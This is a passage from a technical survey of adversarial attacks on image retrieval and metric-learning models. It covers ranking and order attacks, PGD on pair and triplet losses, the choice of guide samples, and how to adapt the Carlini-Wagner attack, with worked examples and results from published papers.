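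A fixed weight has another drawback. The preservation term starts close to zero because the five items are already at the top, so the optimiser can ignore it early on and sacrifice these items later. The 2021 version lets the weight grow with the damage:

$$\xi = \min\big(10^9,\ \exp(\zeta\, L_{\text{QA+}}(\tilde q, C_{\text{SP}}))\big).$$

The attack treats the weight $\xi$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Zhou and colleagues set $\zeta$ to 40,000 on CUB and Fashion-MNIST. The weight is then 1 while the five items are undisturbed, about 55 when the preservation loss reaches 0.0001, and at its cap once the loss passes about 0.0005, so the preservation term is in effect a hard constraint.

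The preservation term makes the query attack much weaker. On Fashion-MNIST at the large budget, the attack raised a candidate from 50% only to 40.3% with the term, compared with 0.5% without it. The lowering attack moved a candidate only to 2.5% with the term, compared with 94.2% without it. A larger budget can even make the attack less effective. On photographs of cars, the lowering attack moved the candidate to 10.0% at a budget of 2/255 but only to 3.8% at 8/255. Zhou and colleagues explain that a larger budget makes it easier to disturb the preserved items, so the penalty dominates the loss and the optimiser uses its steps to pull those items back.

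### Simpler objectives

Many attackers only want the search to return wrong results and don't care where a particular item ranks. They can use a loss with one or two distances. The table lists the common losses for an altered query $\tilde q$, where $p$ is a positive, $n$ a negative and $t$ an image the attacker chooses.

| Objective | Loss | What it needs besides the model and the query | Success |
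|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift | maximise $d(\tilde q, q)$ | nothing | a long shift, or a lower R@1 |
| Push from one positive | maximise $d(\tilde q, p)$ | one positive | the search misses $p$ |
| Pull to one negative | minimise $d(\tilde q, n)$ | one negative | the search returns $n$ |
| Targeted mismatch | minimise $1 - f(\tilde q)\cdot f(t)$ | the chosen image $t$ | the search returns the results for $t$ |
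| Hardest-pair misranking | minimise $[\max_n d(\tilde q,n) - \min_p d(\tilde q,p)]_+$ | labelled gallery items | a lower R@1 |
| Greedy top-1 misranking | minimise $d(\tilde q, n^*)$, with $n^*$ the negative nearest to the clean $q$ | labelled gallery items | a lower R@1 |
| Greedy top-1 translocation | minimise $\sum_x [d(\tilde q,x) - d(\tilde q,c^*)]_+$, with $c^*$ the first result for $q$ | the gallery, without labels | $c^*$ leaves the top few results |

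**Embedding shift** is the easiest to run, and Zhou and colleagues use it because every ranking attack has to move an embedding a long way in some direction. The largest possible shift on the unit sphere is 2, the distance to the opposite point. At the budgets in the earlier table, the attack reached a mean shift of 1.76 on CUB and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, and R@1 fell to 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively.

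The weakness of embedding shift is that it favours no direction, so all points at the same angle from the clean embedding have the same loss, even those whose nearest neighbours still have the right class. The attack also has no direction at the clean image, where the shift is zero, so it needs an initial displacement. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (2021) describes the self metric attack, which avoids this problem by using a noisy copy of the image as the reference.

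The opposite-direction attack of Zheng and colleagues appears to solve the direction problem, since it aims at the point $-f(q)$. On the unit sphere, however,

$$\|f(\tilde q) + f(q)\|_2^2 = 4 - \|f(\tilde q) - f(q)\|_2^2 ,$$

so moving towards the opposite point and maximising the shift are the same objective. They differ only if the attacker works on embeddings before normalisation. There, a shift attack can waste effort on making the vector longer, which has no effect on a ranking by cosine.

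**Pushing from one positive** measures distance from another image. Bai and colleagues use a different photograph of the same person, whose embedding is some way off even before the attack, so the gradient has a direction from the first step. Their push attack therefore isn't quite identical to embedding shift, although Zhou and colleagues say it is. The push loss doesn't directly target the person's other photographs, and the attacker can't know in advance which images will replace the positives in the ranking. **Pulling to one negative** lets the attacker choose the replacement in advance, but the chosen image may start far away, and the positives may still be closer at the end.

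**Targeted mismatch** goes further and tries to copy another image's embedding. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, designed it to protect privacy. A user who wants to search for a sensitive photograph starts from an innocuous one, such as a flower, and alters it until the search engine returns the results for the sensitive photograph. For a starting image $x_c$ and target $x_t$, they minimise

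$$1 - f(x)\cdot f(x_t) + \lambda\,\|x - x_c\|_2^2 .$$

The second term keeps the image close to the flower. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 lowered the distortion from 0.0177 to 0.0008 but lowered the cosine with the target from 0.990 to 0.767. Most of the experiments used $\lambda = 0$, because a search that starts at the flower stops at a solution much closer to the flower than to the target. The results therefore don't show what a small fixed budget can achieve. Zhou and colleagues tested a bounded version with random targets and reached a mean cosine of 0.88 on CUB and 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST.

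Copying an embedding requires detailed knowledge of the system. Tolias and colleagues attacked a search of Paris landmark photographs in which the target queries had a mean average precision of 41.3%. The altered queries matched that score when the attack used the same pooling operation as the system. Pooling condenses a network's grid of activations into one vector. The altered queries scored 4.4 points below the target queries on a system with a different pooling operation. Images optimised on two networks and tested on a third, VGG-16, scored 47.4 points below the target queries, which scored 54.0% on that network.

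Resizing the image also weakens the attack, because the perturbation is mostly fine detail that resizing destroys. In one test at a reduced resolution, the altered queries scored 20.7 points below the real ones. Blurring the image inside the attack's loss cut the gap to 11.9 points.

### Misranking the top results

The hardest-pair objective comes from *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020). It compares the farthest negative with the nearest positive, the pair that the model separates most easily. The loss reaches zero only when every negative is closer than every positive, so the hinge is almost always active. Wang and colleagues use squared distances and a margin, and they train a network to generate the perturbations, while Zhou and colleagues run PGD on plain distances without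 a margin.

In a test on Market-1501 with an l-infinity budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, Wang and colleagues changed the loss and kept the rest of the generator the same. R@1 was 91.8% on clean images. It fell to 28.5% with a conventional misclassification loss, 4.5% with the misranking loss, and 1.4% with the misranking loss and a modified misclassification loss together. Part of the gap between the conventional and misranking losses arises because, as they report, the conventional loss conflicted with a term that keeps the images natural-looking. The modified misclassification loss is a fairer comparison for the misranking loss, and it reduced R@1 to 13.7% by itself.

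Greedy top-1 misranking aims only to make the first result wrong, so it pulls the query towards the nearest wrong item. This should be the shortest route, but on undefended models it was the weakest of three objectives that Zhou and colleagues compared by R@1.

| R@1 (%) | CUB | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9 | 87.6 |
| Embedding shift | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hardest-pair misranking | 0.0 | 0.8 |
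| Greedy top-1 misranking | 14.1 | 6.7 |

This is probably because the nearest negative often lies close to the query's own class. No term pushes the positives away, so the attack can reduce the distance to the negative while a positive remains closer. Adding that term makes the loss the score gap between the nearest negative and the nearest positive.

The order reversed on a Fashion-MNIST model that Zhou and colleagues had trained to resist embedding shift. R@1 was 57.2% after the shift attack, 22.4% after hardest-pair misranking and 17.6% after greedy misranking. When the embedding can't move far, moving it toward a nearby target works better than pushing it as far as possible in an arbitrary direction, and a distant negative is a poor target. An attacker who tries only one objective can therefore badly misjudge a model's robustness.

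Greedy top-1 translocation is the query-lowering loss $L_{\text{QA-}}$ applied to the first result. Zhou and colleagues count the attack as a success if that result leaves the top four, and it succeeded on every query in both data sets. Because this criterion doesn't use labels, the attack also counts as a success when four other photographs of the same shoe take the top places.

They simplified it from a broader goal. Li, Li and colleagues, in *QAIR*, require that none of the original top $K$ results remain in the new top $K$. They assume an attacker who sees only the list of results, so they need a loss that can be computed from two lists. Counting the surviving items is too coarse, so they give the item at position $i$ a weight

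$$\omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} (2^{K-j}-1)}$$

and add up $\omega_i\,\omega_j$ for every item that moves from position $i$ in the old list to position $j$ in the new one. For $K=3$ the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An unchanged list has a loss of 0.625, and swapping the first two items lowers it to 0.375. If the first item disappears and the other two move up, the loss is 0.1875.

The attack estimates gradients from changes in this loss, with help from a substitute model, and it deceived Bing's visual search in 98% of attempts with 33 queries on average. But the last position has zero weight, so the loss can reach zero while the original third result is still on the list.

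### Rearranging chosen items

An attacker may also want to leave a group of products on the first page and change only their order, which affects how often people click on each one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, call this the order attack. For $k$ chosen candidates and a wanted order $c_{p_1}, c_{p_2}, \dots, c_{p_k}$, they write one hinge for each pair:

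$$L_{\text{order}} = \sum_{i<j} \big[d(\tilde q, c_{p_i}) - d(\tilde q, c_{p_j})\big]_+ .$$

With five candidates there are 10 inequalities, and with 25 there are 300. The loss ignores every other item in the gallery, so the candidates could end up in the right order but far down the ranking. Zhou and colleagues therefore add $\xi L_{\text{QA+}}(\tilde q, C)$, which keeps the candidates near the top.

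Requiring the exact order would be too strict a test, so the evaluation uses Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if all pairs are in the wanted order, 0 if half are, and −1 if none are. On Fashion-MNIST, the mean $\tau$ for five candidates was 0.41 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.60 at 16/255, so about 71% and 80% of pairs were in the wanted order. With 25 candidates at 16/255, the mean $\tau$ was only 0.15.

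Some orders are geometrically impossible. If three embeddings lie on a straight line, no query can be farther from the middle one than from both of the others. This is less of a problem for normalised embeddings, because three different points on a sphere never lie on one line. If the $k$ embeddings are linearly independent, as 25 vectors in 512 dimensions normally are, every order has a unit vector that produces it. It is harder to tell whether the attacker can reach that vector with an image within the budget and keep the group at the top.

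Results on Stanford Online Products, a set of product photographs, suggest that the second requirement is needed. For five candidates at a budget of 4/255, the attack without the preservation term reached a $\tau$ of 0.93, but the group's mean rank, counting from zero, worsened from 2 to 974. Giving the term a weight of 1,000 brought the mean rank back to 4.9 but cut $\tau$ to 0.45.

### Squared distance, plain distance or cosine

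The losses above use different measures of closeness. Wang and colleagues use squared distance, Zhou and colleagues use plain distance, and Tolias and colleagues use cosine. For unit vectors at an angle $\theta$, all three are functions of $\theta$ alone, so for one pair they move the altered embedding along the same great circle. They differ in the strength of the push, which is the derivative with respect to $\theta$:

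$$\frac{\partial d^2}{\partial\theta} = 2\sin\theta, \qquad \frac{\partial d}{\partial\theta} = \cos\frac{\theta}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial(1-\cos\theta)}{\partial\theta} = \sin\theta .$$

PGD rescales the gradient at each step, so with a single pair, plain distance, squared distance and cosine distance give the same result up to rounding. With several pairs, PGD adds the gradients before rescaling, so the weight on each pair matters. Squared distance and cosine distance still agree, since the first is twice the second, but plain distance weights the pairs differently. It gives the most weight to items close to the altered image, while the other two give those items almost none and give the most to items near a right angle to it.

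Suppose an attack pushes a query away from a positive at 20 degrees and pulls it towards a negative at 80 degrees. With squared distance or cosine, the pull on the negative is 2.9 times as strong as the push on the positive. With plain distance, the push is 1.3 times as strong as the pull. The two versions of hardest-pair misranking therefore take different steps from the same image, even when both use the same positive and negative.

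## How is projected gradient descent run on a pair or a triplet?

PGD works on a pair or triplet loss mostly as it does on a classifier's loss, because the step and the projection act on pixels whatever the loss measures. The differences are that the attacker must choose the other images in the loss, and that the gradient of a distance sometimes gives no direction for the step.

### The algorithm

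1. Choose the image $x$ to alter, usually the query.
2. Choose the guide samples, the images whose embeddings the attack pushes $x$ away from or pulls it towards. Embed them once and keep these embeddings fixed.
3. Start from $x$ plus random noise within the budget $\varepsilon$.
4. Embed the current image, compute the objective from its distances to the guides, and backpropagate to get the gradient $g$ with respect to the pixels.
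5. Take a step of size $\alpha$, which is $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for l-infinity and $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$ for l2.
6. Project the total change back into the budget.
7. Clip the image to valid pixel values, and go back to step 4 until the steps run out.

The choice in step 1 determines which guides have any effect. As in the ranking attacks, altering a stored item changes only its own distance to the query. An attacker who raises $d(a,p) - d(a,n)$ by altering the positive therefore pushes it directly away from the anchor, and the negative has no effect. Likewise, the positive has no effect if the attacker alters the negative. A triplet attack therefore depends on all three images only if it alters the anchor.

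In verification, the attacker may control both images of a pair. Zhao and colleagues alter both, and each image can then contribute its own shift to the distance. They also show how to respect two budgets at once. They clip each pixel's change to 16/255, shrink the whole change to an l2 length of at most 2.5, and then clip the pixel values. Shrinking never increases the change to any pixel, so the result meets both limits. (They apply this to the output of a trained network, but the same sequence works after a PGD step.)

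### The gradient and the step

The gradient in step 4 comes from the chain rule. Panum and colleagues write it, for the distance between the altered image $x$ and a guide $z$, as

$$\nabla_x\, d(x,z) = J(x)^\top\, \frac{f(x)-f(z)}{d(x,z)},$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every embedding value with respect to every input value. The fraction is a unit vector that gives the direction in which the embedding should move, and $J(x)^\top$ translates it into a change for each pixel. Their networks have 150,528 input values and 128 embedding values, so the full matrix would have about 19 million entries. Backpropagation computes the product without building the matrix. Each step therefore costs one forward and one backward pass, as for a classifier, and extra guides add almost nothing once their embeddings are stored.

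If the network scales its output vector to unit length, the attacker has to differentiate through that scaling too. Doing so removes the part of the gradient that would only change the vector's length.

For the contrastive loss $l_c$ on a pair $(x, x_1)$ in which the attacker alters $x_1$, Panum and colleagues give the update

$$x_1^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_1^t + \alpha\,\nabla_{x_1} l_c\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection into the budget around the clean image. As printed, the formula adds the raw gradient. Their step size is a fixed share of the budget, however, which only makes sense with the rescaled steps in the list above.

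That step size is $2\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ steps. The steps add up to $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, so the attack can reach any allowed point from any random start. With five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each step is 0.004. Bouniot and colleagues let the attack move farther relative to its budget, with 15 steps of size 1 and a budget of 5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

A small error is easy to miss in steps 6 and 7. Most image networks receive pixels that have been rescaled by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, separately for each colour channel. An attack on the rescaled values has to convert its budget. With the usual standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, a single rescaled budget of 0.0685 corresponds to 4/255 in the red channel and about 3.9/255 in the green and blue channels.

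### One step worked by hand

As an example, a network has two inputs and the embedding $f(x) = (2x_1, x_2)$, without normalisation. The query is at the origin, and its embedding is $(0,0)$. The positive's embedding is $(1,1)$, at distance 1.41, and the negative's is $(-2,0)$, at distance 2. The ranking is correct, and the attacker wants to raise $d(q,p) - d(q,n)$ from its current value of −0.59.

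The unit vector from the positive to the query is $(-0.71, -0.71)$, and the one from the negative to the query is $(1, 0)$. Their difference is $(-1.71, -0.71)$. The network doubles its first input and leaves the second unchanged, so the chain rule doubles the first component and gives $g = (-3.41, -0.71)$.

An l-infinity step of 0.2 moves the query to $(-0.2, -0.2)$ and its embedding to $(-0.4, -0.2)$. The positive is now 1.84 away and the negative 1.61. An l2 step of the same size divides the gradient by its length, 3.49, and moves the query to $(-0.196, -0.041)$ and its embedding to $(-0.39, -0.04)$. The positive is then 1.74 away and the negative 1.61. The negative ranks first in both cases. If the budget is also 0.2, a second l-infinity step moves the query to $(-0.4, -0.4)$ and the projection returns it to $(-0.2, -0.2)$.

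A step of 0.1 would have failed, because the two distances are equal where $6x_1 + x_2 = -1$, and the closest point on that line is 0.143 from the origin in l-infinity and 0.164 in l2. Panum and colleagues prove a lemma that gives a safe radius without any search. If an input change of size $t$ can move the embedding by at most $Lt$, then it can change each distance by at most $Lt$ and the difference between two distances by at most $2Lt$. Here $L = 2$ for the l2 norm and the gap is 0.586, so no l2 change smaller than $0.586/4 = 0.146$ can reverse the order, which is slightly below the true minimum of 0.164. For a deep network, $L$ is hard to compute and the available upper limits are usually too loose to be useful, so in practice researchers measure robustness with attacks.

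### When two embeddings coincide

The formula for the gradient divides by the distance, so the gradient is undefined when the two embeddings are identical, as they are when an embedding-shift attack starts from the clean image. Depending on how the software computes the distance, the result is either "not a number", which makes every later step invalid, or zero, which leaves the image unchanged. Squaring the distance doesn't help, because the gradient of the squared distance is zero there.

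The self metric attack, introduced by Bouniot and colleagues, therefore starts from a noisy copy, with noise of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. The noise also affects where the attack ends. In the example above, with a budget of 0.2, l-infinity PGD on the embedding shift moves each input further in the direction of its initial noise. It finishes at one of the four corners of the allowed square, all of which have a shift of 0.45. At $(-0.2,-0.2)$ the negative ranks first. At $(-0.2, 0.2)$ the two distances are equal. At the two corners on the right, the positive still ranks well ahead, at a distance of 1.34 or 1.00 against 2.41 for the negative. An attacker who runs PGD once from a random start therefore has about a one-in-four chance of a clear success, and should use several starts and compare them by the resulting ranking, since the shift is the same at every corner.

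*Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* describes another solution. The attack starts at the clean image but uses as its guide a copy with a random rectangle turned grey. It draws a new rectangle at every step and averages the gradients with momentum. The idea came from examining existing attacks on pedestrian photographs, which seemed mostly to make the model misjudge the colours of the clothes. If the rectangle was already grey, the guide would match the clean image, and the original problem would presumably remain for that step.

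An attack that aims for the opposite side of the sphere can also start with a zero gradient, because the cosine between an embedding and its opposite is −1, the lowest possible value. This may explain a result that Bouniot and colleagues report on Market-1501. With a budget of 5, the opposite-direction attack reduced mAP from 76.0% to 43.7% when the system ranked by Euclidean distance, but only from 77.5% to 75.7% when it ranked by cosine. They took their embeddings before any normalisation, so the Euclidean attack does have a direction to follow at the start, but at first it mainly shortens the vector, which disturbs a Euclidean ranking and leaves a cosine ranking unchanged.

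### When the hinge is already zero

Maximising the triplet loss often fails as an attack on a model trained with that loss, because the gradient can be zero at the starting query. In the worked example, with plain distances and a margin of 0.2, the loss is $\max(0,\, 1.41 - 2 + 0.2) = 0$, and it stays at zero under small changes to the query. The gradient is therefore zero, so an l-infinity attack never moves the query, and an l2 attack divides by zero when it normalises the gradient. A random start only helps if the noise alone brings the query inside the margin.

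The resulting error always overstates robustness. The attack does not change the queries that the model ranks correctly with room to spare, and an evaluation would count them all as robust. The overestimate grows as the model separates its classes better.

The remedy is to drop the hinge and climb the raw difference, as Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, do. Visual place recognition locates a camera by retrieving photographs whose positions are known. For an altered query $x'$, their attack, rank-PGD, raises

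$$s(x') = m + \min_{p \in P} \|f(x')-p\|_2 - \min_{n \in N} \|f(x')-n\|_2 ,$$

where $P$ contains the embeddings of all the correct photographs and $N$ those of the five wrong ones nearest to the clean query. The margin $m$ is a constant, so without a hinge it has no influence on the gradient. The attack uses the $2\varepsilon/T$ step size and returns the image with the highest score found along the way, which need not be the last one. Its first run starts at the clean image, which is safe here because no guide coincides with the query, and any further runs start at random points.

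The hinges that Zhou, Niu and colleagues minimise in their ranking attacks don't cause this problem, because they stay positive until the attacker's inequality holds and go flat only after the attack has succeeded. The second term of the contrastive loss has the same weakness as the triplet loss, since it is zero for any negative further away than $m_{\text{neg}}$. Panum and colleagues write that term without a hinge, so even a distant negative supplies a gradient.

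Kira and colleagues judge success by ranking the altered query against the whole database. This matters because $N$ has only five members and stays the same throughout the attack. If one of the five overtakes every correct photograph, the attack has succeeded, but a wrong photograph outside $N$ could also reach first place, and the score would not reflect it.

One experiment ran rank-PGD with 20 steps against SuperVLAD and BoQ, two place-recognition models built on a large pretrained vision network. On four test sets, clean R@1 was between 68.9% and 92.3% for SuperVLAD and between 74.5% and 93.7% for BoQ. At an l-infinity budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, R@1 fell to 0.0% on every set for SuperVLAD and to at most 0.2% for BoQ. Attacking all 27,592 queries of one test set takes about 6.6 hours per model and budget, so the experiment used at most 1,000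 queries per set.

One of SuperVLAD's layers lets the images in a batch influence one another's embeddings, so if the attacker perturbs several queries together, the attack on each may depend on the others. Kira and colleagues therefore embed every image separately.

### Results on normally trained models

Panum and colleagues systematically tested PGD on models trained with pair and triplet losses. They used three standard retrieval datasets: CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), CARS196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models), and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (120,053 photographs of 22,634 products). They trained on the first half of the classes and tested on the second half, so every test class was new to the model. They also used VisualPhish, which contains 10,558 screenshots of websites from 146 brands and of phishing pages that imitate them, with 717 screenshots in the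 test set.

All the networks were ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet-pretrained weights and produced unit-length embeddings. The margins were 1.0 for the contrastive loss and 0.2 for the triplet loss. The guide for each test image was its nearest neighbour of the same class, which the paper treats as the ideal setting for an attacker. The contrastive loss for such a pair is the distance, so the attack pushes the image away from the item that put it in the right class. The attack ran for five steps with an l-infinity budget of 0.01. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

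| Data set | Training loss | R@1, clean | R@1, attacked | mAP@R, clean | mAP@R, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | contrastive | 59.1 | 3.9 | 21.0 | 3.4 |
| CUB200 | triplet | 59.3 | 4.0 | 21.7 | 3.8 |
| CARS196 | contrastive | 74.0 | 1.4 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| CARS196 | triplet | 74.0 | 0.7 | 21.4 | 1.7 |
| SOP | contrastive | 71.8 | 0.7 | 44.7 | 1.5 |
| SOP | triplet | 69.6 | 0.2 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
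| VisualPhish | contrastive | 78.2 | 35.7 | 73.6 | 34.3 |
| VisualPhish | triplet | 81.9 | 20.8 | 77.0 | 16.8 |

Five steps are enough to destroy the ranking on the three photograph sets, and the choice of training loss makes hardly any difference. The l2 attack at a budget of 4 does similar damage.

VisualPhish is the exception, and Panum and colleagues suspect that the data are responsible. The clean scores suggest how. On CUB200, mAP@R is about a third of R@1, so an average bird image has many wrong neighbours close behind its first right one. On VisualPhish, mAP@R is nearly as high as R@1, so the classes form compact groups with few outsiders nearby, and a query has to move further before a wrong item ranks first. The attack may also be too weak, because it takes only five steps and pushes the query away from one screenshot without steering it towards a wrong one. A model that keeps a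 third of its accuracy under this attack might keep much less under one that pulls the query towards a wrong item.

### Which guides to use

Bouniot and colleagues call the positive in a push attack a pushing guide and the negative in a pull attack a pulling guide.

Pushing the image away from one guide also moves it away from that person's other photographs, by the triangle inequality. If the altered image is 1.5 from the guide and another photograph of the same person is 0.3 from the guide, the altered image is at least 1.2 from that photograph. This lower bound shrinks as the person's photographs spread out, and is only 0.5 for a photograph 1.0 from the guide. Pushing may also move the image into an empty part of the embedding space, where it has to move a long way before anyone else's photographs are closer than the person's own. Pulling the image toward a guide avoids this.

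The furthest-negative attack of Bouniot and colleagues combines the two and uses several of each. For every other identity available to the attacker, it averages the embeddings of that person's photographs and measures how far the average is from the attacked image. The identity with the largest distance supplies the pulling guides, and the person's own photographs supply the pushing guides. Each step then follows the sign of

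$$\sum_{z \in \text{push}} \nabla_x\, d(x,z) \;-\; \sum_{z \in \text{pull}} \nabla_x\, d(x,z).$$

Each guide contributes a unit vector in the embedding space, however far away it is, so the balance between pushing and pulling depends on how many guides there are of each kind. If the image's embedding lies halfway between the embeddings of two photographs of the same person, both used as pushing guides, their unit vectors point in opposite directions and cancel out, and only the pulling guides give the attack a direction.

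Bouniot and colleagues start this attack at the clean image and draw the guides from the query set, which contains that image. Unless the code excludes the image from its own pushing guides, the first step includes the distance from the image to itself, and the gradient is undefined.

The next table gives their mAP percentages on Market-1501 with altered queries, an l-infinity budget of 5 and 15 steps.

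| Training loss and ranking distance | Clean | One pushing guide | Own clean image as guide | Furthest-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Euclidean | 76.02 | 3.20 | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| Cross-entropy, cosine | 77.53 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Triplet, Euclidean | 67.72 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Triplet, cosine | 67.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An attacker with no other photographs does about as well as one with a single photograph of the same person. Using several guides helps most in the first row, possibly because the cross-entropy model spreads each person's photographs more widely, so one guide represents the others less well. The furthest-negative attack took 310 seconds for all 3,368 queries, and the attack with one pushing guide took 260.

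Bouniot and colleagues ran the pushing and pulling parts of the furthest-negative attack separately, with about four guides each. Pushing worked better at small budgets, pulling worked better at budgets of about 5 or more, and the combination beat both at every budget. Pulling towards a randomly chosen person was always weaker than pulling towards the furthest one. With enough budget, a distant target works better because the image ends up among images of other people, and all the images of its own person end up at the bottom of the list.

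These differences matter little when every attack leaves an mAP below 4%, but they grow on models that resist attack. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, tested all three attacks on Market-1501 at a budget of 8/255. On an undefended ResNet-50, the mAP was 1.3% with one pushing guide, 0.3% with the image as its own guide and 0.2% with the furthest-negative attack. On the model they had trained to resist such attacks, it was 37.6%, 50.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Using the image as its own guide therefore overestimated the defended model's mAP by 18 points compared with the furthest-negative attack.

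The furthest identity is a suitable target for an attack on mAP, but it may be the wrong target for an attack on a resistant model's R@1. On the resistant Fashion-MNIST model, pulling towards the nearest negative lowered R@1 more than pulling towards a distant one. Kira and colleagues also use the nearest wrong items.

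## How is the Carlini-Wagner attack rebuilt when there are no class scores?

The Carlini-Wagner attack is useful when nobody knows in advance how large a change a ranking can withstand. Its size term, tanh variable and search over the constant $c$ don't depend on class scores, so only the failure penalty has to change. The new penalty must be computable from the model's embeddings, positive while the attack is failing, and zero or negative once it has succeeded.

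### The distance gap

A labelled gallery supplies this quantity through the score gap of the nearest-neighbour classifier. With $P$ for the gallery items of the query's class and $N$ for all the others, the gap is

$$g(x') = \min_{n \in N} \|f(x')-f(n)\|_2 - \min_{p \in P} \|f(x')-f(p)\|_2 ,$$

the distance to the nearest negative minus the distance to the nearest positive. The attack then minimises

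$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(g(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\big).$$

To make the search return a particular class, an attacker takes the first minimum over the items of that class and the second over all other items. Apart from its sign and a constant margin, $g$ is almost the same as the score that rank-PGD maximizes, but rank-PGD uses only five wrong items.

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ needs a new scale. Class scores have no upper limit, so a lead of 4 or 40 may be possible, but by the triangle inequality a lead in distance can't exceed the distance between the positive and the negative. If they are 0.6 apart and the attacker sets $\kappa = 1$, the hinge loss never reaches its minimum, and the attack keeps enlarging the perturbation to gain slightly more lead.

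The two-input example used for PGD has the embedding $(2x_1, x_2)$, the positive at $(1,1)$ and the negative at $(-2,0)$. The smallest l2 change that reverses the order moves the query from the origin to $(-6/37, -1/37)$, a distance of $1/\sqrt{37}$, or about 0.164.

Whether the attack finds this point depends on $c$. With $c = 0.03$ and $\kappa = 0$, the attack fails because the size term balances the penalty when the query has moved only 0.053, about a third of the way. When $c$ is about 0.09 or higher, the objective has its minimum at this point.

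Squared distances make the problem easier. The difference between the two squared distances is $2 + 12x_1 + 2x_2$, because the quadratic terms cancel, so its gradient is $(12, 2)$ everywhere. That direction leads straight to the closest point, and the threshold for $c$ is $1/37$, about 0.027. For any network and any fixed positive and negative, this difference is linear in the embedding. With respect to the embedding, a linear penalty therefore avoids the uneven gradient that led Carlini and Wagner to reject cross-entropy. The two thresholds also show that $c$ has to be tuned separately for each penalty.

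### What the true minimum looks like

For a nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels, with no network in between, the smallest change has an exact solution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, take each wrong-class item $x_j$ in turn and look for the smallest $\delta$ that brings the query $z$ at least as close to $x_j$ as to every right-class item $x_i$:

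$$\|z+\delta-x_j\|^2 \le \|z+\delta-x_i\|^2 \quad \text{for all } i .$$

The $\|\delta\|^2$ terms cancel here too, so every condition is linear in $\delta$. Minimising a squared length under linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. The smallest answer over all $j$ is the exact minimum.

With one positive and one negative, the query's embedding must move by at least the difference between its squared distances to the two items, divided by twice the distance between the items, to reverse their order. In the example, this is $(4-2)/(2\sqrt{10}) = 0.316$. The network stretches an input change by a factor of at most 2, so no input change smaller than 0.158 can reverse the order. The lemma of Panum and colleagues gave 0.146. The formula's bound is always at least as large as the lemma's, because the query's distances to the two items add up to at least the distance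 between them.

Moving the query in a straight line towards each wrong item and keeping the shortest successful change doesn't always find the smallest change. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, wrote that this method finds the optimum when only the nearest neighbour counts, but Wang and colleagues showed that it doesn't, and that the result can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the query is at the origin, the positive at $(1, 0)$ and the negative at $(1, 0.1)$. The straight line to the negative crosses the boundary after a distance of 0.50, but a sideways move of 0.05 is enough. An objective that only pulls the query towards one negative has the same weakness.

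Their MNIST experiments also show why an attack works poorly when it follows only the nearest positive. They examined 100 of these quadratic programs, each with about 7,600 conditions. At the solution, about 50 conditions were tight on average, meaning that the altered digit was exactly as far from about 50 right-class images as from the wrong-class image. Near such a point, an attack that follows only the current nearest positive keeps changing direction.

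The exact method stops working once a neural network computes the embedding, because the conditions are still linear in the embedding but no longer linear in the pixels. The attacker has to go back to using gradients.

### Hinges over guide samples

Sitawarin and Wagner built their attacks for classifiers that take a majority vote among the $k$ nearest training items. An item counts if it is among those $k$, and its exact distance doesn't otherwise matter. Their 2019 attack replaces this yes-or-no rule with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, applied to each guide sample's distance minus a threshold $\eta$. The attack picks the guide samples once, all from one wrong class, and keeps them and $\eta$ fixed.

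Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, replaced the sigmoid with a hinge. Written for an embedding network $f$ and guides $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the objective is

$$\min_\delta \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big\{ w_i\big(\|f(z_i)-f(x+\delta)\|_2^2 - \eta^2\big) + \Delta,\; 0 \big\} + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The weight $w_i$ is $+1$ for a wrong-class guide and $-1$ for a right-class one. A wrong-class guide adds to the penalty until it is inside the threshold, and a right-class guide until it is outside. The small constant $\Delta$, for example $10^{-5}$, prevents ties. Here $c$ multiplies the size of the change instead of the failure penalty, so a larger $c$ gives a smaller change and a less reliable attack.

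Half the guides are the nearest items of the query's own class, and the other half come from the wrong class whose items lie closest on average. With $k = 1$, one guide of each kind is enough. The threshold starts at the distance to the nearest item, which is the positive, and the two hinges then add up to

$$(d_n^2 - \eta^2 + \Delta) + (\eta^2 - d_p^2 + \Delta) = d_n^2 - d_p^2 + 2\Delta ,$$

the squared distance gap plus a tiny margin.

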